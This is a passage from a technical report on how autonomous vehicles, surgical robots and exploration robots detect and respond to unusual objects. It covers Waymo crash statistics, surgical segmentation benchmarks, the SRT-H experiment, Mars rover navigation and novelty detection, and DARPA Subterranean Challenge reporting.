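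NHTSA reviewed videos of the crashes. A video can show a car hitting a stationary object, but the car's log is needed to tell whether the software detected it. When an object is only partly in the lane, the detector can also fail in a way that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a trailer is 2 metres wide and its last 40 centimetres stick out into the lane. If the detector's box covers everything except those 40 centimetres, the IoU is about 0.8, which most tests would score as correct, but the planner would treat the lane as clear. A safety test should therefore measure how far off the box is at the edge nearest the car's path.

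Some crashes have little to do with unfamiliar objects. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for a place where children were likely to appear. A detector can't recognize a child who is hidden from its sensors, so the relevant question is how fast the car should have been going.

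### Avoiding an object without naming it

Lidar and radar measure where something is before any software gives it a class, so a car can use them to drive around an object it can't name. One common way to use these measurements is an *occupancy map*, which divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one is filled. A laser pulse that returns from a cell raises the probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. If a cell starts at 50%, the update is:

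new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is filled given only the latest reading, and a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. If each of three returns gives p = 0.7, the log-odds rise to 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, which is a probability of about 93%. The planner then looks for a path through empty cells. The formula assumes the readings are independent, so repeated returns from the same patch of spray can push the probability too high.

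The Tempe crash shows that knowing which cells are filled isn't enough when an object moves. Uber's software put unknown objects in a class called "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A class-free system also has to estimate speed, for example by matching filled cells from one moment to the next or by using radar, which directly measures speed towards or away from the car.

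Some objects are difficult even for these sensors:

- **Thin objects** can fall between laser pulses. With 0.4 degrees between a lidar's horizontal scan lines, the lines are 35 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 7 centimetres apart at 10 metres. Ignoring the width of the beam, a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick has about a 6% chance of being hit in one sweep at 50 metres, and 29% at 10 metres.
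- **Flat objects**, such as a plank or a sheet of metal, lie so close to the road that software may delete them along with the ground. Standing water can reflect a pulse away from the sensor, and lidar can't reliably measure its depth.
- **Soft objects** cause errors in both directions. A plastic bag, steam or tall grass can look solid, while dark fabric may reflect too little light to be detected far away. Radar usually gets a weaker return from a mattress than from metal.
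- **Overhanging objects**, such as a branch or a lorry's raised tail lift, leave the road beneath them empty. A map that ignores height can't distinguish a bridge from a barrier at windscreen level.

Radar works in darkness and most rain, but many automotive radars locate objects too imprecisely to tell a stopped car from a metal sign above it. Some systems therefore give less weight to radar returns from stationary objects, which makes them more likely to miss real stationary obstacles.

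Objects that are hard to sense also appear in crash records. NHTSA (2026) classed 77% of a set of 144 frontal impacts involving automated vehicles as impacts with stationary or other objects. Contributing factors included fallen debris, chains and cables, and automatic gate arms. A human was driving in a few of these crashes, and the 77% isn't a failure rate because it doesn't account for how often cars avoided similar objects. The crashes are still a good reason to include such objects in a test.

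Class-free sensing also can't interpret a scene. Lidar can find the post that holds a ramp-closure sign but can't read the sign reliably, and it doesn't protect against stickers that change a sign's apparent meaning.

### When slowing or stopping is the safer response

If a car detects something it can't interpret, it can slow down, stop, pull over or ask a remote assistant for help. Slowing early helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h needs only 10 metres from 30 km/h.

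Braking also has a cost if the object turns out to be a plastic bag. Suppose p is the probability that the obstacle is real, H is the expected harm of hitting it and B is the expected harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If hitting the obstacle would be 99 times as harmful as braking needlessly, the car should brake once the probability of an obstacle, p, exceeds 1%. A lorry close behind makes needless braking more harmful, but gentle slowing is much less harmful than an emergency stop, so a car can start slowing on weak evidence and brake harder as the evidence improves. Uber's one-second delay prevented this early slowing. It reduced needless braking, but at 43 miles per hour the car covered about 19 metres in that time.

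Stopping isn't safe everywhere. A car that stops in floodwater may need rescuing, and one that stops on a freeway may cause a crash behind it. The Dallas Observer describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo cars also shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When a whole fleet reacts to the same event, many cars can block the streets at once.

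A fallback can also conflict with another rule. The recalled cars stopped for some school buses but then moved because their software prioritized keeping out of the way. Builders should test pairs of rules that require opposite actions and check whether the car maintains its safe response until the danger has passed.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These incidents come from a fleet with a strong published safety record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the same cities. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by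 July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

Both articles quote these percentages without confidence intervals, which matter most for rare, serious crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 23 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 2. That is a reduction of 91%, but the 95% confidence interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be from 69% to 99%. With 20 crashes against an expected 230, the reduction is the same but the interval narrows to between 87% and 95%. The human rate is also uncertain, which these intervals don't take into account.

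The human crash rate must also include the same kinds of crash as the robotaxi rate. Police records omit many minor crashes between human drivers, while robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts, so comparing the two directly can make robotaxis look worse than they are. Koopman's objection concerns the opposite bias, because cars that drive only in low-risk conditions can look safer than they are.

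Crash counts without mileage are even less informative. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026. That may mostly reflect how many of the autonomous cars on the road belong to Waymo, and a crash can be the other driver's fault. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

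On this evidence, Waymo's cars very probably cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the roads where they have driven most. The main figures come from the company, but the outside analyses support the same conclusion. The evidence about deaths is weaker, because deaths are so rare that even 100 million miles falls well short of RAND's minimum for a comparison.

#### What an overall rate shows about rare objects

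An overall crash rate limits how much harm all unusual objects together can be causing. Suppose a fleet has 14 injury crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 77. Mattresses, overturned lorries and everything else that is hard to detect can't have caused more than those 14. Allowing for chance, the combined rate of injury crashes they cause is probably below 24 per 100 million miles, as long as the cars, software and roads stay much the same.

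The rate can't show that the car handles any particular object. If the same fleet met an overturned lorry once every 10 million miles and hit it every time, it would have ten such collisions in 100 million miles. If one in five of these collisions injured someone, the total would rise from 14 injury crashes to 16, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 79%. Chance alone often changes a count of 14 by three or four, so nobody could detect a complete failure to handle overturned lorries from that figure.

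Dangerous behaviour may also not show up in a crash rate. Waymo's filing on school buses reports no collisions, although Austin's school district described one car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road. To find such failures, a company has to count encounters and near misses as well as crashes.

A long record with few injuries is good evidence about average risk. Once someone has found a specific fault, though, high mileage can be a reason to expect more failures of that kind, because every mile driven with the fault is another chance for it to cause one. After reports of cars passing school buses, NHTSA cited the fleet's 100 million miles in concluding that earlier, unreported incidents were likely.

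## Judging the evidence from clinical robots

Most surgical robots don't act on what a learned model recognises. With the widely used da Vinci system, a surgeon controls every movement from a console. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 by how much they do on their own. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6% are at level 3, where the robot performs a whole task under supervision. If a model mislabels an instrument on a level 1 robot, the error may mislead the surgeon but can't make the robot move a blade.

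More autonomy doesn't always mean more reliance on recognition. *Surgery 4.0* describes eye lasers and bone-milling robots that cut tissue by themselves, but they follow a programmed sequence after a surgeon has set the parameters or approved the plan. Authors also number the levels of autonomy differently, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. Asking which movements depend on a learned model is more useful than comparing autonomy levels. Camera control is a likely example. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the roboticist Axel Krieger mentions a recently approved system that moves the camera to follow the operation but doesn't move the surgical tools.

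### Moving to a new hospital

In *RobustSurg*, Ali, Richards and colleagues (2025) measured how well recognition carries over between hospitals. They trained segmentation models, which give every pixel a class, on images of gallbladder operations from a centre in Strasbourg, then tested them on 150 images from each of two German hospitals. The table shows a standard model's IoU as a percentage, here comparing exact pixel areas instead of boxes.

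| Class | Strasbourg | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 94.9 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Gallbladder | 93.1 | 46.0 | 25.9 |
| Grasper | 89.5 | 51.9 | 44.1 |
| Hook (a cutting tool) | 91.8 | 20.4 | 17.9 |
| Average of all eight shared classes | 93.6 | 44.5 | 41.0 |

The paper's average for Strasbourg is 87.7, but it covers 13 classes, including some difficult ones that the German images lack. On the same eight classes, the average fell by about half. The hook did worst, and Ali and colleagues report that models confused hooks with graspers because the new hospitals used instruments from other makers, which were unfamiliar versions of known instruments.

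The team's method removes features that vary with colour and texture, then restores those that help to tell classes apart. It raised the averages at the new hospitals to 48.6 and 50.4. The paper reports the larger gain as 23%, a relative figure equivalent to about nine percentage points. The method worked much better when only the lighting changed. When models trained to outline polyps under white light were tested under narrow-band light, the standard model's IoU fell from 81.4 to 64.3, but the new method's fell only from 81.7 to 78.3. Correcting for colour therefore seems to be a smaller problem than adapting to another hospital's instruments, camera angles and patients.

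### Keeping each patient's images together

The images from each German hospital came from a single operation, so an unusual patient could account for part of the drop. The Strasbourg score may also be too high. Ali and colleagues split the 8,080 Strasbourg images at random into training (80%), validation (10%) and test (10%) sets, and they describe no step to keep each patient's images in one set.

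Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If a random split puts 80% of consecutive frames in the training set, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is also there is:

1 − 0.2² = 96%

The model can then do well by memorizing a particular patient's liver, the lighting that day or a scratch on the grasper, none of which helps with the next patient. Some of the drop between Strasbourg and the German hospitals might therefore also have appeared with a new patient in Strasbourg.

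A builder should assign patients to the training, validation and test sets before extracting any frames. Everything from one patient belongs in the same set, including repeat operations, views from a second camera and edited copies of images. A separate test should hold out whole hospitals.

The report should also give the number of patients. If a model makes no serious error on 10,000 frames from ten patients, the 95% upper bound on the share of patients with such an error is still about 26%.

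### Smoke, blood and dim light

In real operations, smoke appears mostly where a heated tool touches tissue, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the tool's position. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solved this by recording the movements of two da Vinci arms over animal tissue and replaying them under different conditions. They used a fog machine for smoke and fake blood for bleeding, and turned down the camera light.

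The models were trained on 6,600 clear images and tested on three recordings made with a separate camera set-up. They only had to mark which pixels belonged to a tool. The table shows the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the marked area and the true tool area, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Clear | Smoke | Blood | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
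| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.867 | 0.750 | 0.741 |
| SAM3, with a text prompt | 0.613 | 0.405 | 0.512 | 0.002 |

UNet++ and nnU-Net scored the same on clear images but very differently on images with blood, so a test on clear images couldn't have shown which was safer. Blood caused errors by hiding parts of real tools, whereas models sometimes mistook pale smoke for a tool.

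SAM3 scored near zero in dim light, so a monitor that uses it to confirm a detector's labels might reject almost every instrument in an operation that dark. The long prompt, which listed several tools, may explain some of SAM3's poor results, but the score on clear images shows that the prompt worked to some extent.

When Ding and colleagues added images of all the conditions to the training data, UNet++'s score rose to 0.969 with smoke and 0.966 with blood, close to its score on clear images. In dim light it reached only 0.941, probably because dark images contain less information. More training data can therefore largely fix the problems with smoke and blood, but dim light also requires better lighting or another sensor.

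Ding and colleagues also ran a public competition that provided only clear images for training. The best scores were 0.966 with smoke, 0.942 with blood and 0.910 in dim light. But the teams knew which conditions to expect, and many added artificial smoke, blood or darkness to their training images. Ding and colleagues caution that this robustness may not extend to other disturbances, such as a fogged lens.

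### The SRT-H experiment

On their project page, *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues describe a system they tested that uses learned vision to control a da Vinci robot during one part of a gallbladder removal. The robot places three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cuts each tube between its clips. Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that freeing the gallbladder from the liver is a separate stage. ZME Science therefore overstates the result in reporting that the robot removed gallbladders.

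The system in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* uses two models. Every three seconds, a planning model processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It outputs an instruction for the next step and indicates whether the robot needs to correct itself. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Neither model outputs bounding boxes around objects, so engineers can't check a list of detections and have to infer recognition errors from wrong instructions or movements.

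The team trained the system on recordings from more than 30 pig gallbladders and tested it on eight others, all outside the body. The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight without a person correcting it, which was the criterion for success. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. In one of the team's videos, it missed the gallbladder with its grasper and tried again. The training data included such recoveries because the researchers had deliberately started some demonstrations from a bad position. The planner correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. It could still succeed because it could try again three seconds later. Trying again can fix a badly aimed clip applier, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong tube.

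Eight successes in eight attempts give a 95% upper bound of 31% on the failure rate. Counting corrections instead of procedures barely changes this. If the robot recovered from all of about 48 slips, the upper bound on its failure rate is 6% per slip, which over the roughly six slips in a procedure still allows about a 30% chance of failure.

Even that bound applies only to similar organs in similar conditions. An organ outside the body doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The team used red dye to imitate blood and reports that the robot still performed well, but dye changes the colour of the scene without creating a growing pool that hides the tubes. ZME Science reports that the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through the small openings of keyhole surgery. The team compared the robot with only one surgeon, and the robot was about 41% slower but moved more smoothly.

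The experiment is good evidence that a learned system can recover from small mistakes on organs it hasn't seen before. That justifies trials in live animals, which Krieger named as the next step, but not use in patients. An earlier robot, STAR, stitched intestines in four live pigs, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. STAR used markers on the tissue and a special 3D endoscope, so its results are weak evidence for a system that relies on ordinary video.

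### Identical clips, extra ducts and matching instruments

SRT-H's instructions include "place second clip on left tube", so the robot has to keep track of identical clips on two similar tubes. If it counts two clips as one, it may add an unnecessary clip. If it counts one clip twice, it may cut a tube that isn't properly closed, and bile or blood could leak out. Another of the team's videos shows the clip applier aiming at both tubes at once before the planner corrects it. The project page doesn't give a rate for this error.

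A builder could reduce the risk by having the clip applier count the clips it releases. The robot would cut only if that count matched the number of clips visible on the tube. The two counts have different weaknesses, since the applier can't detect that a clip has fallen off and the camera can't detect one hidden behind tissue.

A duplicated duct or vessel is a harder problem. Some people have a second artery to the gallbladder or an extra bile duct, but SRT-H's steps refer to one left tube and one right tube. This resembles a detector's fixed class list, because the robot has no step for a third tube even if its cameras show one clearly. Training on more normal gallbladders wouldn't add that step. A safer robot would hand over to the surgeon whenever it found anything other than two tubes, and its builder would have to test it on specimens chosen for their unusual anatomy.

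Neither Ding and colleagues' test nor Ali and colleagues' test measures how often a model merges or swaps matching instruments. The first puts all tools in one class and the second puts all graspers in one class, so a model that marked two touching graspers as a single object could get a perfect score in both. A robot can use the positions of its joints to identify the instruments on its own arms, but not those that an assistant is holding.

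### Counting sponges and needles

Staff count sponges, needles and instruments to make sure none remain in the patient. *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification* puts the rate of retained objects at roughly one in several thousand operations. In many of these cases, staff had recorded the final count as correct, which is another reason counting software should show where each item is.

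Counting a whole tray is harder than finding one instrument. In *Artificial intelligence model for automated surgical instrument detection and counting*, Deol, Henning and colleagues (2024) used 1,004 images containing 13,213 tools of 11 types, about 13 per image. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of missing each tool, it would find all 13 only 88% of the time (0.99^13).

The measured error rates for sponges are for detection rather than counting. A system that correctly reports "gauze present" can still miss the second of two sponges. *Minimization of occurrence of retained surgical items using machine learning* describes two methods for finding gauze, including blood-soaked gauze, in endoscope video. Their sensitivities (the medical term for recall) were 94% and 97%. The more accurate method was too slow to run live on standard hardware.

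Another system looks for sponges on X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in the detection of non-biological materials* reports that the system found 97.7% of sponges in X-rays of cadavers but raised false alarms on 13.4% of normal X-rays taken after surgery. If one patient in 5,000 had a retained sponge and a hospital X-rayed everyone, it would get about 670 false alarms for each retained sponge. The system would be more useful after a failed count, when a retained sponge is much more likely. It recognises only certain sponges, so an X-ray without an alarm doesn't rule out a needle.

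### Choosing a response to an alarm

When a surgical robot's monitor raises an alarm, the safest response depends on what the instrument is touching.

| Response | When it may be suitable | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The instrument is clear of tissue | Tissue that moves with breathing pulls against a rigid tool |
| Hold with limited force | A grasper is supporting an organ | The organ slips, or bleeding continues |
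| Retract | The instrument is open and empty, with a clear path out | A closed grasper tears tissue, or the tool hits something behind it |
| Hand over to the surgeon | The robot can't tell which tube to cut | The surgeon needs time to understand the situation |

Suppose the alarm comes while a clip is half closed around the bile duct. Stopping leaves the duct partly crushed, and retracting may tear it. Closing the clip fully may be safest if the robot has identified the tube with high confidence. Otherwise, it should hold still with limited force while the surgeon decides. Builders therefore need to choose a response for each step of the operation and test it on moving tissue. If there is any doubt before a cut, which can't be undone, the robot should wait for confirmation.

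The response must also come in time. If an alarm depended on a planner that checks the scene every three seconds, an instrument moving at 5 millimetres per second could travel 15 millimetres between checks. Krieger's team ran SRT-H slowly so that people could intervene, and a hospital that ran it faster would leave less time to do so. The surgeon can override SRT-H by voice or touchscreen, according to ZME Science, but must notice the problem first. A handover test should measure how long a surgeon who has been watching an uneventful operation takes to regain safe control.

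Other clinical robots often have simpler choices. A robot that sorts medicines can set aside a package it can't identify and ask a pharmacist. A delivery robot can usually stop in a corridor, but it should then move to the side if it safely can, because it might block a team rushing to an emergency.

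## Judging the evidence from exploration robots

A surgeon can take over from a robot in seconds, but a Mars rover's operators usually learn of a problem hours after it happens. They also cannot repair a broken wheel or tow the rover out of sand. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal typically takes more than 12 minutes each way. Planning adds a much longer delay. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which Curiosity's team has about ten hours to study new images and send commands for the next Martian day, or *sol*.

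Training images are also scarce. *MANTLE* (2026) describes AI4MARS, a large set of terrain labels for 35,000 images from three rovers. SearchAD, the collection of rare road objects, has 12 times as many images. A new landing site may also look unlike any earlier one. Finally, an unusual object may be the purpose of the mission, as when a meteorite that obstructs the wheels is also a discovery for the scientists.

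### How Mars rovers divide the work

The Perseverance rover avoids obstacles mainly by measuring their shape. Its navigation software, ENav, compares the views from two cameras to build a height map, then ranks possible paths. *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021) explains that a second program, ACE, checks the best-ranked paths by estimating the highest and lowest position each wheel could reach and testing the worst case. None of these steps requires identifying the object, so the check works for unfamiliar kinds of rock.

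Learned models can make this search faster. In *MLNav* (2022), the rover can choose one of 14 turns on the spot and then two arcs, each from a set of 11, which gives 1,694 paths. A learned model helps ENav try the most promising ones first. On complex simulated terrain, this reduced collision checks by 25% with about the same success rate. A bad prediction wastes time but can't approve a dangerous path, because ACE still has to check it. Builders of other machines could also use a learned model to order the options and a separate check to approve them.

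Height maps don't show how slippery the ground is. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a model to predict this from 43,000 images that Perseverance took over 45 kilometres of driving. They measured slip as:

slip = distance between the wheel-based and camera-based positions / distance the wheels should have covered

If the wheels turn far enough to travel 1 metre but the cameras show only 0.7 metres of movement, slip is 0.3. For each patch of ground, the model predicts a low, middle and high value (q10, q50 and q90), and the planner uses:

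cost = the larger of q50 and (q90 − q10)

A sand ripple with predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gets a score of 0.6 because the model predicts slip. A boulder with predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.8 because the model's predictions are uncertain. The score therefore also warns of unfamiliar ground.

The model reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.816 for the best alternative. But people and ENav had already steered the rover away from the worst ground, so the data contain few cases of severe slip, which matter most. Chiu and colleagues also connected the model to ENav on a test rover on Earth, but they had to run it on a separate computer because the onboard one was too weak. Their software averages the learned score with measured tilt and roughness before applying a threshold. A builder who copies it should check that a low predicted slip can't cancel out a hazard that the cameras measured.

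In December 2025, engineers also let a VLM, Anthropic's Claude, plan routes from orbital images and slope data. Perseverance drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. The engineers first tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, and ScienceAlert reports that the rover's own navigation took over once it had the waypoints. With no reported failures in two drives, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 78%. The results also reflect the whole chain of checks, not just the VLM.

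### Finding objects that nobody listed

Engineers can give recognition software more autonomy over what a rover studies, because a mistake there rarely endangers the rover. Curiosity's AEGIS software already selects rocks for one of the rover's instruments without waiting for instructions from Earth. *Novelty detection* searches more broadly, for anything unlike the usual scenery.

In 2019, Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues compared four novelty detection methods on 477 Curiosity images, each with six colour bands (*Comparison of Novelty Detection Methods for Multispectral Images from the Mastcam Instrument*). They marked 237 novel regions, such as meteorites, mineral veins and drill holes, in 156 of the images. They trained the methods only on tiles from typical images. They also separated the training and test images before cutting them into tiles, which avoids the leak between neighbouring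 frames that can inflate surgical results. The test mixed the 237 novel tiles with 1,302 typical ones, and each method ranked them by novelty.

| Method | Novel tiles in the top 15 | In the top 50 | In the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds a tile, and scores the error) | 13 | 26 | 64 |
| Singular value decomposition (does the same with a simpler formula) | 9 | 19 | 72 |
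| Generative adversarial network (also scores how unlike a typical tile it looks) | 3 | 19 | 66 |
| RX (Mahalanobis distance for each pixel) | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Random choice, on average | 2 | 8 | 31 |

The autoencoder would have given scientists excellent top-ranked results, but even the best list of 200 left out more than two thirds of the novel tiles. RX did worse than chance on the longer lists, apparently because it reacted to image compression errors.

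The best method also depended on the kind of novelty, but the pattern differed between the team's two papers. In 2019 the adversarial network was best at finding drill holes and brushed spots, which stand out by their shape. The later paper, *Comparison of novelty detection methods for multispectral images* (2020), reports that RX and one type of autoencoder found novel shapes that the adversarial network missed. The two papers used different test sets, so a mission team should compare methods on its own images before choosing one.

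Horton and colleagues nevertheless chose RX for Curiosity's planners because its heat maps are easy to interpret. They ranked each image by its highest pixel novelty score rather than its average. In a thumbnail of 14,000 pixels, a 10-by-10 patch that scores 50 against a background of 5 raises the average only to 5.3, so averaging would hide the patch. But with their method, one faulty pixel can put a dull image at the top of the ranking.

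#### Newer tests on Mars and under water

*VAD4Space* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer methods on a later version of the same Mars dataset. The best was PatchCore, which scores each tile by its nearest-neighbour distance. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.705 for the best earlier method, although it used only three colour bands. When novel tiles made up only 5% of the test, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.80, but its average precision was 0.16, where random ranking would give about 0.05, so scientists would still have to look through many ordinary rocks.

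The team then let some novel tiles into the training data, as could easily happen when nobody has time to inspect a whole archive. PatchCore's AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, probably because it had stored the novel features as typical. PaDiM, which summarises the training features instead of storing examples, fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. If the test kept all 426 typical tiles, it had only about 22 novel ones, so small differences in AUROC mean little. Another method improved from 0.51 to 0.70 with the contaminated data, which is hard to explain. PatchCore's drop is still large enough to justify contaminating the training data when testing any method that stores examples.

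In *DINO-Explorer*, Jin, Lessa and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for underwater robots that predicts the next video frame's features and reacts when the prediction is wrong, after allowing for the robot's own movement. They ran it on 178 minutes of North Sea recordings and asked 15 people to mark novel events, first without seeing the alarms and then by judging clips the alarms had selected.

| Measure | Without seeing the alarms | After judging the selected clips |
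|---|---|---|
| Agreed events that the alarm caught | 47.5% | 78.8% |
| Alarms that people confirmed | 11.8% | 56.8% |

People may have overlooked real events the first time, or the selected clips may have influenced them. The true values probably lie between the two columns. Taking a clip every 12 seconds, regardless of content, caught 26.5% of the events in the first column, and 8.6% of those clips were confirmed. The alarm therefore found more events but was only slightly more precise.

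Jin and colleagues also report that correcting for the robot's movement cut false alarms by 45.5%. But the annotations people made without seeing the alarms confirmed 11.8% of alarms with the correction and 12.0% without it, so the benefit seems to depend on the second round of judging. The system ran on a server at about four frames per second, and the team has not yet tested it on board a robot.

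### The Subterranean Challenge

The Subterranean Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested teams of robots in tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. The robots searched for listed objects, such as backpacks, drills, ropes and dummy survivors. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) gives the main rules. A team earned a point for naming an object correctly and placing it within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could send up to 40 reports per run, and only one person could control the robots and view their data.

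That paper also says that a team lost a point for reporting an object twice, while *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), by another team, says that a repeat only wasted a report. Either way, a team couldn't report every box its detectors drew.

Lei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Early Recall, Late Precision*, describe how Team CoSTAR, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reduced its reports in the 2021 final event:

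1. A YOLO detector on each robot found candidate objects, and a filter removed those of the wrong colour.
2. The robot combined detections of the same class that matched in direction and distance, using lidar to estimate range.
3. It sent only objects it had detected several times, with at most four pictures of each.
4. The base station merged nearby reports of the same class, including those from different robots.
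5. Software ranked the remaining reports by confidence, colour, size and number of detections.
6. The operator accepted or rejected each one.

The table shows how many different objects remained after each stage, for three robots in each run.

| Stage | Preliminary run, real | Preliminary run, false | Final run, real | Final run, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and colour filter | 9 | 278 | 4 | 479 |
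| Sent by the robots | 9 | 99 | 4 | 113 |
| Merged at the base station | 9 | 48 | 4 | 48 |
| Submitted by the operator | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the preliminary run, the detector produced 9,064 boxes, which Lei and colleagues estimate would have taken a person 19 hours to review. Reviewing the merged list took 7.5 minutes of a 30-minute run. This is strong evidence that combining repeated detections saves an operator's time. The evidence about missed objects is weaker, because thirteen encounters without a miss only give a 95% upper bound of 21% on the miss rate, and it is unclear how the team would have counted an object that the detector never boxed.

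In the only recorded loss, the operator rejected a real backpack that appeared far away in a dark area. Merging objects by distance can also combine separate objects that are close together, as in indoor maps. Lei and colleagues warn that it can even combine objects on different floors of a building.

CoSTAR scored more objects than any other team in that preliminary round but finished fifth in the final, where all its robots together scored 13 of 40 objects. Recognition didn't decide that result, because the three robots in the table had trouble exploring the course and came across only four objects that a camera could detect.

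The operator for another team, MARBLE, accidentally submitted the same fire extinguisher twice. Two of the team's robots also measured raised carbon dioxide in nearly the same place. This made the operator more confident that one of the hidden gas sources was there, but the report failed. The gas probably came from something else, so the second robot's measurement could not confirm that a hidden source was there.

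In the other published accounts, a person also made the final choice. Team CSIRO Data61's operator reviewed every report, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), and in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) a supervisor could reject or rename each detection. A rover that must act before Earth can reply has no one to check its detections, so CoSTAR's list before the operator's review, which was only 8% to 16% correct, is a better guide to what the rover would have to work with.

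### When two places look the same

A robot mapping an unknown place has to recognise when it has returned to an earlier spot so that it can correct the errors that have built up in its estimated position. *Perceptual aliasing* occurs when two different places or rocks look so alike that the software treats them as the same one. The false match then enters the map and shifts every later position.

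Suppose a robot passes a junction in a tunnel and, 40 metres further on, an identical one. Its wheels and sensors measure the 40 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. The software wrongly matches the junctions, which amounts to a measurement of 0 metres, with an assumed error of 1 metre. Ordinary mapping weights each measurement by one over its squared error:

distance = (40 × 1/4 + 0 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 8 metres

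The map now puts the second junction 32 metres from its true position. The Subterranean Challenge gave points only for objects reported within 5 metres of their true position, so the robot would earn no points for any object it found after that, even with a perfect detector.

A robust method reduces the weight of a match that disagrees with the rest of the map. One common formula multiplies the weight by:

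w = (c² / (c² + r²))²

Here r is the disagreement divided by the match's assumed error, and c sets how much disagreement is tolerable. With c = 3, the false match has r = 8 at the 8-metre estimate, so w is 0.015. Solving again gives 37.7 metres, and one more round brings the estimate back to almost exactly 40. If the robot really had returned to the first junction and its sensors had drifted by 3 metres, w would stay above 0.9 and the match would stay in the map.

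Applying this rule at full strength from the start can reject good matches if the first estimate is poor. *Graduated non-convexity* therefore begins with almost equal weights and tightens the rule in steps. In *Robust Incremental Smoothing and Mapping (riSAM)*, McGann, Rogers and Kaess (2022) adapted this approach to run while the robot moves, and report that on standard datasets it beat existing methods that also do so.

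When several robots share a map, another option is to keep the largest group of matches that agree with one another. *Towards Collaborative Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) describes this approach as popular. Both remedies depend on false matches disagreeing with other evidence. In a corridor with identical doors every 10 metres, a whole group of matches could be wrong by one door and still agree. A builder should test the robot in such a place and measure both how many matches it rejects and how far its reported positions move after a false match.

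### Stopping or continuing without help

When an alarm sounds and nobody can answer in time, the robot can wait or carry on. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of which leads to greater losses, so the table compares the two options by inference from the cases above.

| Response | Risk to the robot | Lost science |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait for instructions | Low for a parked rover, but high for an underwater robot in a current | Often a sol on Mars, or the rest of a one-hour search |
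| Take another picture from a new angle | Low if the robot moves over ground it has already crossed | A few minutes |
| Return to where the radio last worked | Moderate, since the route is known but uses battery power | The time spent travelling |
| Continue on a path that passes the geometric check | Slip and other dangers that shape doesn't reveal | A valuable rock may be left behind |

For a Mars rover, the balance usually favours stopping. Suppose a rover has N sols of work left, waiting costs one sol, and continuing has a probability p of ending the mission. Waiting is better when:

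p × N > 1

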